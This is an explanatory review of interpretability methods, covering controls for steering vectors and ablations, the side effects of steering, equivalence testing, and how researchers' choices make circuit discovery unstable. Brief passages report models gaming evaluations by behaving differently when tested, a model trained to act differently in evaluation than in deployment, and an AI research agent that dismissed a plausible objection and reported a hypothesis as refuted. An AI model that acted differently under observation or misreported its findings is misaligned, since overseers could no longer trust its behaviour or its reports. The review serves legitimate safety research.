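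By Smith's account, the team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but thinks confidence requires more work. It also advises caution about safety claims based on steering. This position is reasonable, because the shelf result removes one argument for Anthropic's interpretation without showing that the interpretation is wrong. Preliminary results also suggested that vectors meant to change what the model thinks a test is for may work at least as well as vectors meant to hide the test, but those results need the same controls.

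### Ablations of the same size

As with steering, if accuracy falls when a researcher ablates a component, the cause may be the loss of what the component computed or just the disturbance from removing it. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated the two causes in a family of image classifiers. These models combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence while keeping a running summary.

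They replaced each block's output x with its average x̄, which amounts to adding the difference

Δ = x̄ − x

The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), the control might add (0, 3, 2, −1). Both have a length of √14, but the shuffled version no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The "content effect" is the accuracy under the control minus the accuracy under the real ablation, so it is positive if losing the content lowers accuracy further.

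Removing one block from the smallest model lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the shuffled control lowered it by almost exactly as much. Averaged over all blocks, the content effect lay between −0.044 and +0.016 points (90% interval), well within the 0.10-point margin that Kousar and Zia had fixed after a pilot and before the main runs. The method can detect the loss of content, since the same test found content effects of up to 4.2 points for a block in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 in Swin-T, two models with only attention blocks.

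Shuffling can put a large number where the model normally has small ones, which might itself do damage and hide a content effect. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of some numbers at random. This keeps the size of each number in place, but leaves about half of the change identical to the real ablation. The pooled content effect stayed within similar bounds.

Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the average over blocks. A second measure avoids this by squaring the effects and comparing them with the total damage. By this measure, content accounted for a similar share of the accuracy loss in the smallest MambaVision model and in Swin-T, and a much larger share in DeiT-Small. The near-zero result is therefore partly due to how little any single block matters in MambaVision.

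Removing all the blocks of one type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the individual removals added together, and far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks. The blocks therefore do have an effect, but they seem to compensate for each other, which tests of single blocks can't detect.

The controls also showed that the attention blocks are at locations in the network several times more sensitive to a push of a given size than the locations of the Mamba blocks. Someone who compared the two types by raw damage could therefore mistake a sensitive location for an important component.

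### Patching through a dormant pathway

A matched control can show that a direction is special without showing that the model normally uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) describes how this can happen with subspace patching, in which a researcher copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. According to Kousar and Zia's summary, the patch may work by activating a normally dormant pathway instead of the one that carries the feature.

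Suppose, for example, that the activation has two entries. The first is 1 when the prompt is about the Colosseum and −1 when it is about the Louvre, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but later layers would raise the logit for "Rome" if it were positive. The activations are (1, 0) for the Colosseum and (−1, 0) for the Louvre, and neither entry explains how the model normally distinguishes the two prompts.

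Now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The Colosseum activation has a component of 1/√2 along v, and the Louvre activation has −1/√2. Replacing one with the other adds √2 × v, which is (1, 1), so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1 and the model answers "Rome". The patch works because the unused first entry differs between the prompts, and the diagonal direction v carries that difference into the dormant second entry. Random directions would rarely work as well, so a search for the most effective direction could find v, and comparing it with random directions would not reveal the problem. Patching each entry separately would reveal it, because copying the first changes a value that no later layer uses and copying the second replaces 0 with 0.

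Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. A model may spread a feature over several entries, and a direction that correctly captures the feature can still be split mathematically into a part that later layers ignore and a part that looks dormant. Wu and colleagues attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in real models to how those directions were trained and evaluated.

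The reply weakens the claim that any direction with such parts is an illusion. But a successful patch still may not act through the model's usual pathway, as the two-entry example shows, so researchers have to test whether the patched activation resembles one that the model produces by itself. Shih and colleagues studied steering vectors that worked even though restoring the natural activation at the same layer did not, so an intervention can succeed in practice without reproducing a natural activation.

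### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best way to change a fact in a model is to edit the weights where activation patching locates it. This should be true if patching shows where the model stores the fact. The paper used causal tracing, a form of patching in which a researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores activations one place at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. According to Kousar and Zia's summary, the location found by tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit.

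Tracing identifies activations that carry the information while the model recalls a fact, whereas editing requires a place where changing the weights can alter the answer. That place might be before or after the one where the fact is stored.

Tracing results had supported editing methods such as ROME, and the success of those methods seemed to confirm that tracing had found where a fact was stored. The matched control for that inference is the same edit at a different layer. If the edit works equally well there, the original edit's success is not evidence of where the fact was stored. The edit may still be useful, and the tracing result may still correctly describe how the model recalls the fact.

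### Positive controls

The controls described so far guard against false positives, while a positive control checks that the method can detect a real effect. The researcher applies the method to a case where the effect is known to exist. If the method finds nothing there, its negative results in other cases are weak evidence that an effect is absent.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses one in a study of whether steering a model towards one behaviour also brings out another. In a Qwen model without the study's special training, steering towards the first behaviour did not bring out the second. The two could have been unconnected, or the test questions could have been unable to bring out the second behaviour at all. A separate experiment steered directly towards the second behaviour, and it did appear in that test. Each condition had only ten questions with one answer each, so the study could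 still have missed a weak connection.

For evaluation awareness, a positive control requires a model that is known to behave differently when tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes how to make one. The researchers trained a model partly on documents stating that it writes Python type hints (notes in code about the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering then made the model act as if deployed during evaluation. The researchers knew what deployed behaviour looked like, which nobody knows for Claude or GLM-5. The result shows that steering can work, though a difference trained in on purpose may be easier to remove than one that arose by itself.

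Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that a positive control can reveal a broken measurement. The research examined how models decide to refuse requests, including whether the direction for refusal lies within a "moral" subspace, a set of three directions built from moral and non-moral texts. It measured the share of a direction's length that falls within the subspace, from 0 to 1. A low value for refusal would seem to show that refusal has little to do with morality.

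As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson measured moral directions that were not used to build the subspace. At the token where an OLMo model decides whether to refuse, these directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions, drawn to vary as the model's activations do, had a 95th percentile of 0.557. Since the measure could not distinguish known moral directions from random ones, a low score for refusal would have been uninformative.

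The reason is that the activations at that token vary in few dimensions. The paper estimates the effective number with the participation ratio,

PR = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

where each λ is the variance along one of the main directions of variation. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while one variance that dwarfs the rest gives a ratio close to 1. At the decision token the ratio was 14.7. A random direction in a space of 14.7 dimensions has a typical share of about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, within a three-dimensional subspace. With 4,096 equally used dimensions it would be 0.03. Reblitz-Richardson says that the moral directions scored below random ones, but 0.40 to 0.47 is close to this typical value, so it is more accurate to say that they scored about the same. The measure fails either way.

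Random controls can also fail. In a Qwen model, a single entry of the activation accounted for 59% of the variation. Random directions drawn to match that variation nearly all pointed along that entry, and their 95th percentile on the moral measure was 0.92, which hardly any direction could have beaten. In the OLMo model, where the largest entry accounted for 1.4% of the variation, the 95th percentile was 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing each entry by its standard deviation before drawing the random directions. This raised the effective number of dimensions from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in a Llama model. The evidence comes from one research programme and four models, and most of the failures appeared in only one or two of the models.

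## Measuring side effects

A matched control can show that a vector makes answers more polite because of its direction, but it can't show that the direction changes nothing else. If the steered model also agrees more often with false statements, that matters for safety and weakens the theory that the vector represents politeness. The vector may represent something broader, such as deference, which would explain both changes. Raters who score only politeness could not distinguish between these two explanations.

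Even the score for the targeted behavior can hide a side effect. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs as intended in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text. In fine-tuned models, which have had further training, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and aggregate scores did not show this.

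For example, suppose a model completes 100 sentences, 48 with a stereotype, 32 against the stereotype and 20 with something unrelated. A benchmark multiplies the share of related completions (0.8) by a balance score, which is the smaller related group divided by half of all related completions (32/40, also 0.8), to get 0.64. Steering then turns 15 of the unrelated completions into related ones, so the counts become 57, 38 and 5. The balance score is still 0.8, but the share of related completions is now 0.95, so the benchmark score rises to 0.76. The model looks less biased even though it produces more stereotypes. Reporting the three counts separately would show the increase.

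A side effect can also cancel out the benefit. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested vectors meant to stop models from following misleading cues in a prompt, such as a user's mistaken opinion. The vectors corrected 7–20% of the errors the cues caused and preserved at least 90% of correct answers. If 300 of 1,000 answers are such errors and the other 700 are correct, a vector that corrects 20% of the errors fixes 60 answers but may spoil up to 70 correct ones.

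The experimenters also asked the same questions without the cues. Accuracy was 94–98% with the debiasing vectors and 99% with a random vector at the same strength. The paper reasonably concludes that accuracy stays high, but the comparison also suggests that most of the loss comes from the vectors' direction rather than their strength. The debiasing vectors therefore seem to affect more than the response to cues.

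### From spot checks to benchmarks

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 review on the Alignment Forum, reported that steering vectors tended to make models perform worse, often considerably, and that many papers had either not measured the decline or measured it in ways that understated it. The review recommended running small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring perplexity on well-written text. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so it rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text. Both checks take little compute and can detect serious damage, but neither would show that a politeness vector also makes a model more deferential.

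In the same year, Anthropic published a case study on steering features related to social bias. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that steering one concept can unintentionally change others. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, another forum post, compared prompting with a commercial tool for steering features and found that steering had trouble keeping text coherent. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Sprejer and colleagues then scored both the target behaviour and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

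Which abilities to check depends on what could plausibly go wrong. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, stay intact.
- Control specificity means that a closely related behaviour stays intact. A model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
- Robustness specificity means that the model also stays safe when users try to trick it.

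Control specificity matters most when testing a theory about what a vector represents. Vectors for deference and politeness would probably both leave arithmetic unchanged, so an arithmetic test can't distinguish them, but a test of whether the model still corrects a user's mistakes could. Yet Goyal and Daumé's tally showed that researchers seldom check closely related behaviours.

### Spillovers in nine areas

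Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of closely related behaviours so far, *SteeringSafety*. They applied five steering methods to three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two methods (DIM and ACE) remove a direction from the activations, and three (CAA, PCA and LAT) add one. The aims were to suppress refusal of harmful requests and to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of social bias. After each intervention, they tested the model in nine areas, using 18 datasets in all.

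They call the size of the side effects "entanglement":

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. The table gives entanglement in percentage points, averaged over methods and models, with the harmful share of the squared change in brackets.

| Area tested | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
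|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | 	target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | target |
| Refusal | target | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

"Social behaviours" covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, posing as human and trying to prolong conversations. The largest single spillover was in this category, where scores were up to 76% worse. Suppressing refusal made moral judgement up to 26% worse. The table leaves out political views, where no direction counts as harmful. Steering against hallucination shifted these views by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model.

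Reasoning hardly changed. A researcher who tested only general ability would therefore have missed almost all of these side effects.

Some of the smaller figures may be mostly chance, because each test of a social behaviour has only about 110 prompts. If steering changed 10% of the answers, with each change equally likely to be for better or worse, the score would typically shift by √(0.1/110), or 3.0 points. The 3.7 and 4.2 points for social behaviours are not much larger than that, but 12.9 is far too large to be chance. The harmful shares fit this explanation, because random changes would be harmful about half the time. A GPT-4o judge scored these behaviours, and its agreement with people in earlier research was only moderate to good (a kappa of 0.71), so Siu and colleagues advise treating the results as trends.

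The table also shows steering results after filtering for side effects. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination was often more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

They also tried steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the target prompts. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering and had about as few side effects as filtered steering. It was less successful in other cases. When they used it to steer Llama away from contradicting a supplied text, the model became partly willing to help with harmful requests, far more biased and less moral.

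Siu and colleagues summarise the trade-off by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio can be high even when a vector does very little. One of the highest ratios, 8.37, was for using LAT to reduce bias in Qwen, but no successful bias intervention closed even 20% of the gap between the unsteered score and a perfect one. Showing the gain and the loss separately is more informative.

### Loss plotted against gain

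In their test suite, SteerScope, Yang and colleagues plot the gain in the target concept at each steering strength against the average loss on eleven measures. These cover fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, precise instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Each loss is a share of the measure's full range, so an average of 0.10 means that the measures got worse by 10% of their range on average.

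Stronger steering generally produced both larger gains and larger losses. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused a greater average loss. One of the best methods, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 in the smaller Gemma model and 1.30 in the larger one, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that learn a vector by training generally had better trade-offs than methods that calculate one from average activations.

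The comparison depends on how much weight each measure gets, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of them, no method beat prompting on both gain and loss. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

But A-PSR achieves little by not losing to prompting on both concept expression and side effects. It expresses the concept more strongly but has larger side effects, so the choice depends on how much someone values the concept. Users can also adjust the strength of steering, which they could not do with the prompts in this comparison.

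An average loss can also hide large changes in individual scores. If steering raises one score by ten points and lowers another by ten, SteerScope's average is 0, while entanglement as Siu and colleagues define it is 10. An average of 0.09 could come from a loss of nine points on every measure or an almost total collapse on one. The eleven measures often ranked the methods differently. Refusal of harmless requests, in particular, had weak or negative correlations with most of the other measures.

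Some loss of relevance may be unavoidable when the target is to express a concept. An answer about French grammar that has to mention alcohol will be less relevant than one that doesn't. Prompting gives an idea of how small this loss can be. In the smaller model, on a test with English prompts, it raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. A single-layer version of A-PSR raised the concept score by only 0.78 and lowered relevance by 0.59, so most of that loss wasn't necessary to express the concept.

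Side effects also depend on the inputs. Yang and colleagues chose steering strengths using English prompts and then tested the methods in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller model, a method called HyperSteer had almost the same effect on the concept in English (0.79) as in the other languages (0.80), but the loss of relevance grew from 0.34 to 0.72 and the loss of fluency from 0.16 to 0.45. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, 11 had a larger loss of relevance in the other languages. Testing only on the kind of prompt used to tune the vector can therefore understate its side effects.

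### Linked concepts or an impure vector?

A defender of the politeness theory could reply that politeness and deference may be linked inside the model, so that no intervention could change one without changing the other. The side effect would then be a finding about the model rather than a fault in the vector.

Yang and colleagues found that weak steering towards some concepts slightly improved accuracy on MMLU, and that reversing the vectors removed the gains or turned them into losses. They suggest that the concepts and the abilities are entangled, which these results may support. The effect of reversal makes it unlikely that just any small disturbance would have improved accuracy. But if a vector contains something besides its concept, such as a writing style that the training examples shared, reversing the vector reverses that too, so the concept may not be what changed the accuracy.

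A better test is to change the concept without using the vector. If politeness and deference are linked, prompting or training a model to be more polite should also make it more deferential. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) examined a suspected link between social bias and hallucination without steering vectors, comparing three states of bias in seven models for five kinds of social bias. The state of bias had a significant effect on hallucination in 85 of 105 comparisons. The effect appeared for hallucinations related to unfairness, but not for common ones. If a vector against bias also reduced hallucinations, this link could explain a drop in those related to unfairness, but not a drop in common ones.

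Researchers can also build a second vector for the same concept by another method. If a side effect comes from a link between concepts in the model, both vectors should produce it. But when Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination (making unsupported claims), the PCA vector also reduced intrinsic hallucination (contradicting the supplied text), while the CAA vector increased it. A fixed link between the two kinds of hallucination can't explain opposite side effects. However, the two methods add their vectors at different tokens, so the vectors may not be the only cause.

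Sometimes a side effect is the opposite of what you would expect from two behaviours that seem related. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama towards better moral judgement, two of the methods also increased both kinds of social bias.

A third approach is to try to separate the two effects. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a method called SAE-Targeted Steering. It uses a sparse autoencoder to measure how a vector changes other features, then builds a new vector that affects a chosen feature with as few other changes as possible. If the new vector still makes answers more polite but no longer makes them deferential, the two effects are separable. Failure would be weaker evidence that they are inseparable, since a better method might succeed.

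Two behaviours may share some, but not all, of their internal mechanisms. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* examined refusal, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Different behaviours shared internal representations, but changing one could affect a second more than changing the second affected the first. This could happen if the influence runs one way. For example, detecting that a request is harmful may lead a model to refuse, while pushing it towards refusal need not make it detect harm. Unequal effects can also arise because one behaviour is easier to change or measure.

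The study of misleading cues also found partial overlap. A vector made to counter one kind of cue helped somewhat against others, but the vector made for each cue always worked best against it.

Even if politeness and deference really are linked, the original claim must be narrowed, because a direction that inevitably changes deference too does not represent politeness alone. The argument that a side effect is part of the concept is also more convincing if the researcher predicted the link before seeing the results. If researchers can call any side effect part of the concept after seeing it, no side effect could count against their theory.

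### When a test finds no side effect

Suppose a paper reports that steering had no significant effect on accuracy. This may mean that steering did no harm, or that the test was too small to detect it. If a model answers about 60% of questions correctly in both conditions, and each condition uses its own n questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n)

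With 200 questions per condition, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so a measured drop of two points in accuracy is compatible with a true loss of more than eleven points or a true gain of more than seven. With 14,000 questions, about the size of the full MMLU test, the margin is 1.1 points. The small benchmarks that *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommended are therefore useful for detecting serious damage but can't show that there was no damage.

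Asking the same questions in both conditions narrows the margin considerably. Some questions are harder than others, and when the two sets differ, one may happen to contain more hard ones. With a single set, this difference disappears and only the answers that change matter. Let b be the share of questions that go from right to wrong and c the share that go from wrong to right. The margin is then

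margin = 1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose steering turns 10 of 200 answers from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, so b = 0.05 and c = 0.03. Accuracy again falls by two points, but the margin is now only 3.9 points. If each condition used different questions, a researcher would need about 1,200 per condition to get the same margin. The advantage of using the same questions shrinks if steering changes more answers. If the steered answers were unrelated to the unsteered ones, 48% of them would change and the margin would return to 9.6 points.

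Equivalence testing can show that any loss is too small to matter, which a finding of "no significant loss" can't do, even with a narrower margin. The researcher first states the largest tolerable loss, then has to show that the true loss is smaller. In the usual version, the whole 90% interval for the change, which leaves out 5% at each end, has to lie within the tolerated range. If only losses matter, only the lower end has to stay above the limit. Kousar and Zia used such a test for their ablations of single MambaVision blocks.

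In each row of the following table, accuracy falls from 60% to 58%, and the tolerable loss is three points. The rows that use the same questions assume that 8% of the answers change.

| Test | 90% interval for the change | Significant loss? | Loss shown to be below 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 different questions per condition | −10.1 to +6.1 | No | No |
| The same 200 questions | −5.3 to +1.3 | No | No |
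| The same 14,000 questions | −2.4 to −1.6 | Yes | Yes |

The smaller tests find no significant loss but can't rule out a loss of five or ten points. The largest test establishes both that there is a loss and that it is tolerable by the chosen standard. If a paper reported only significance, the largest test would look like the worst result for steering, although it is the only reassuring one.

If steering causes no loss and changes 8% of answers, asking about 550 questions both with and without steering gives an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below three points. With different questions in each condition, it takes about 3,300. Choosing the limit requires a judgement about how much loss matters. A three-point loss on a general exam may be acceptable for a chatbot but not for a medical tool. In a test of a theory, a sensible limit is the loss caused by a matched control, since any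 intervention of that size might cause as much loss.

Testing for many side effects at once raises the chance of a false positive, so Siu and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons. The correction also makes real side effects harder to detect, which favours steering if readers take every non-significant result as a sign of safety. Equivalence tests avoid this problem, because steering can be called harmless on eleven measures only if it passes on all eleven.

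SteerScope tests most methods on 10,000 MMLU questions at each strength, which gives a precise average for each method. But most methods use a different vector for each of the 500 concepts, so each vector is tested on only 20 questions. If 8% of answers change, the margin of error for one vector is about 12 percentage points. A method with no average loss could therefore include vectors that do real harm, offset by others that help. Showing that a particular politeness vector leaves other abilities intact takes hundreds of questions for that vector alone.

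## Confirmation bias and the choices left to the researcher

A test with thousands of questions gives a precise estimate of the effect of one vector at one layer and strength, scored in one way. The researcher has to choose all four, usually after seeing some results. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes, can influence these choices even when the researcher is honest.

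Suppose a researcher believes that a vector represents politeness. Adding it at layer 8 has no effect, so they decide that layer 8 is too early and try layer 16. There, strength 4 seems to work but strength 8 produces nonsense, so they choose 4. They drop the prompts that ask for computer code, because politeness hardly applies to them. The judge model's score has barely moved, but the answers contain "please" and "thank you" more often, so they count those words instead, which seems more objective. Each step is reasonable, but if the first attempt had succeeded, the researcher would have kept the coding prompts and the judge's score without questioning them.

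This range of defensible choices is called analytic flexibility. With eight layers, five strengths, three sets of prompts and two metrics, a researcher can run 240 versions of one experiment. The researcher also chooses which outputs to display. If one answer in twenty is strikingly polite, 200 prompts yield about ten such answers, enough to fill a page with convincing transcripts.

Failures are easy to explain away. A researcher who finds no effect in a small model can say the model is too small to have the concept, then present success in a larger model as a confirmed prediction. *Reproducibility* (2025) uses the term "postdiction" for forming or improving a hypothesis to explain results already seen, and warns that relying on it leads to overconfidence and false positives.

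Researchers can mention an inconvenient explanation and still dismiss it without good reason. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI agent that reported a hypothesis as refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had simulated. In its report, the agent noted that the simulated data might be harder than real data, called this "plausible", and then dismissed it with arguments that did not address it. An earlier version of the simulated data, with a much stronger signal, had allowed 100% accuracy.

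### Twenty tries and the best of twenty

If an intervention has no real effect, one test still has a 5% chance of giving p < 0.05. With twenty independent tests,

chance of at least one such result = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If a researcher tests an intervention at twenty layers and reports only the one where it worked, readers can't tell that there were other tests. Each extra layer raises the chance that at least one test succeeds by luck, though somewhat less than an independent test would, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. The usual correction, dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, works only if the researcher counts every try, including those abandoned after a glance at a few outputs.

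In many sciences, the cost of each experiment limits how many researchers can run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that experiments on AI models no longer have this limit. It asks researchers to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the final hypotheses.

Selection also exaggerates real effects. Each measured effect is the true effect plus some error, and the setting with the highest measurement tends to have a favourable error. Suppose twenty settings all raise politeness by 0.30 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.14 because it averages only 50 answers. The largest of twenty independent, normally distributed errors is 1.87 standard errors on average. The "best" setting will therefore appear to raise politeness by about 0.30 + 1.87 × 0.14 = 0.56 points on average, but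 its measured effect on new prompts will average 0.30.

If the settings really differ, the winner is usually both better and luckier than the others. When true effects and errors are both normally distributed,

expected true effect = M + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (measured effect − M)

Here M is the average effect over all settings, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and σ is the standard error of each measurement. If τ and σ are equal, half of the winner's lead over the average disappears on new data. With four times as many prompts, σ halves and only a fifth of the lead disappears.

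### One behaviour under 15,840 settings

These calculations show what flexibility could do. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured its actual effect in circuit discovery, the search for the subnetwork behind a model's behaviour. It studied GPT-2 small on the "Alice and Bob" sentences described earlier, where the model has to name the person who receives something. Mahale's version of the model's wiring diagram has 32,491 connections linking 144 attention heads, 12 other processing blocks, the input and the output. Discovery methods estimate how much each connection matters and keep the top ones as the circuit.

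Mahale listed seven choices that an analyst has to make and took every option from a published implementation. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on the software's own standard task, which left six. Two of the seven kinds of ablation don't use corrupted prompts, and the other five each work with four kinds of corrupted prompt, which makes 22 combinations. The total number of ways to combine all the choices was 6 × 22 × 4 metrics × 3 size thresholds × 2 prompt variants × 5 random seeds = 15,840.

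Mahale's question came from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. Such filings are of little use if two competent analysts would make different claims about the same model. A fixed program converted each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale preregistered the program and the decision rules, and drafted an abstract in advance for each of the two possible outcomes.

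The rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit for 8,279 combinations, so only 7,561 produced a claim. Disagreement is the chance that two of these, drawn at random, give different claims:

disagreement = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1)) / (N(N − 1))

N is 7,561 and n is the number of combinations that gave a particular claim. The result was 73.2% (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%), far above the 20% threshold Mahale had set. The combinations gave nine different claims, so the highest possible result was about 89%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%.

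Agreeing on one choice in advance did not solve the problem:

| Choice that all analysts make the same way | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed (which prompts the analysis samples) | 73.1% |

Mahale says that the two most common claims contradict each other, but much of the conflict comes from comparing huge circuits with tiny ones. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim, which must be "early layers, distributed" because no other claim occurred that often. These circuits therefore account for most of that claim's 3,107 cases. Each includes at least 15% of the model's connections, so it barely narrows down where a behaviour is located.

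A fairer comparison uses circuits of the same size and claims that mention only the layers. Disagreement then falls to 27.1% (25.5% to 28.6%). There was no disagreement among the largest circuits, but the rate was between 34% and 58% for each size up to 2,000 connections. Excluding the largest circuits would raise the average to about 45%, so the problem is worst for the compact circuits that researchers usually want.

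Mahale concedes that discovered circuits still gave more stable claims than random circuits of the same size. When the claims include size, disagreement was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. Without matching for size, random circuits looked more stable, with 67.7% disagreement compared with 73.2% for discovered ones. Mahale treats this as an artefact, because large random circuits touch every component and so always give the same claim.

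If different circuits do the same computation, the choice between them would not matter. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits answered the same examples correctly. They agreed on 60% of examples, but nearly all of that agreement would be expected by chance given their accuracy (a kappa of 0.015). The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, though, which is close to guessing if the test is a choice between two names. A careful researcher would reject a circuit that can't do the task, and a third of the surviving combinations produced circuits with only ten connections. The study therefore measures how much disagreement published settings permit, which may be more than careful researchers would have in practice.

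It also covers only one model and one task. Mahale had preregistered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it.

### Other models and smaller choices

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) give evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that the problem extends beyond GPT-2. They ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters, using three standard tasks. To imitate collecting new data, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged only 0.56, and the Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 ones.

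Changing the analysis could matter even more. In one Llama model, on a task about which year is later, one published configuration gave a circuit that overlapped by only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. Both circuits reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 0.20 and 0.19. A researcher who checked only the error rate would have had no reason to doubt either circuit.

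Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They point out that a unique circuit could still exist when the results are unstable, since better estimates or more data might reduce the instability.

Researchers can easily overlook some choices that affect their results, such as how to break ties in a ranking. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two networks that predicted steps in simple logic proofs, an ordinary one and one in which training had kept 75% of the weights at zero. The networks' lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but much less when ties were broken at random. A fixed rule can pick the same tied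 heads in both networks, and the resulting overlap is not evidence about how the networks work. Other findings held up better. For example, when Sheng and Fu extracted the compact circuits again, the training conditions ranked in the same order by circuit size.

### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers can also reach different conclusions because each team tests its own theory. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine reorderings of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings, a and b, and has to output the single reordering c that has the same effect as applying one and then the other.

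They concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix and multiplies the matrices for a and b. It then favours the answer c for which

trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

is largest. Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For the right c, the three matrices cancel out to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Two sets of such traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. Ablating the parts that mattered according to the theory destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did no harm and often helped.

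Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all the reorderings that put a given object in a given place. A neuron adds one number that depends on a and another that depends on b, and the sum is zero if the combined reordering belongs to the neuron's coset. Five objects and five places make 25 such cosets, enough to identify any of the 120 answers without multiplying matrices.

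Their interventions also supported this. Removing the neurons that did not follow the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both numbers also left it unchanged, while reversing only one reduced it to zero, as their theory predicted. They found no sign of matrix multiplication apart from a trivial case with single numbers. They also showed that their own theory predicted the earlier evidence from logits and ablations.

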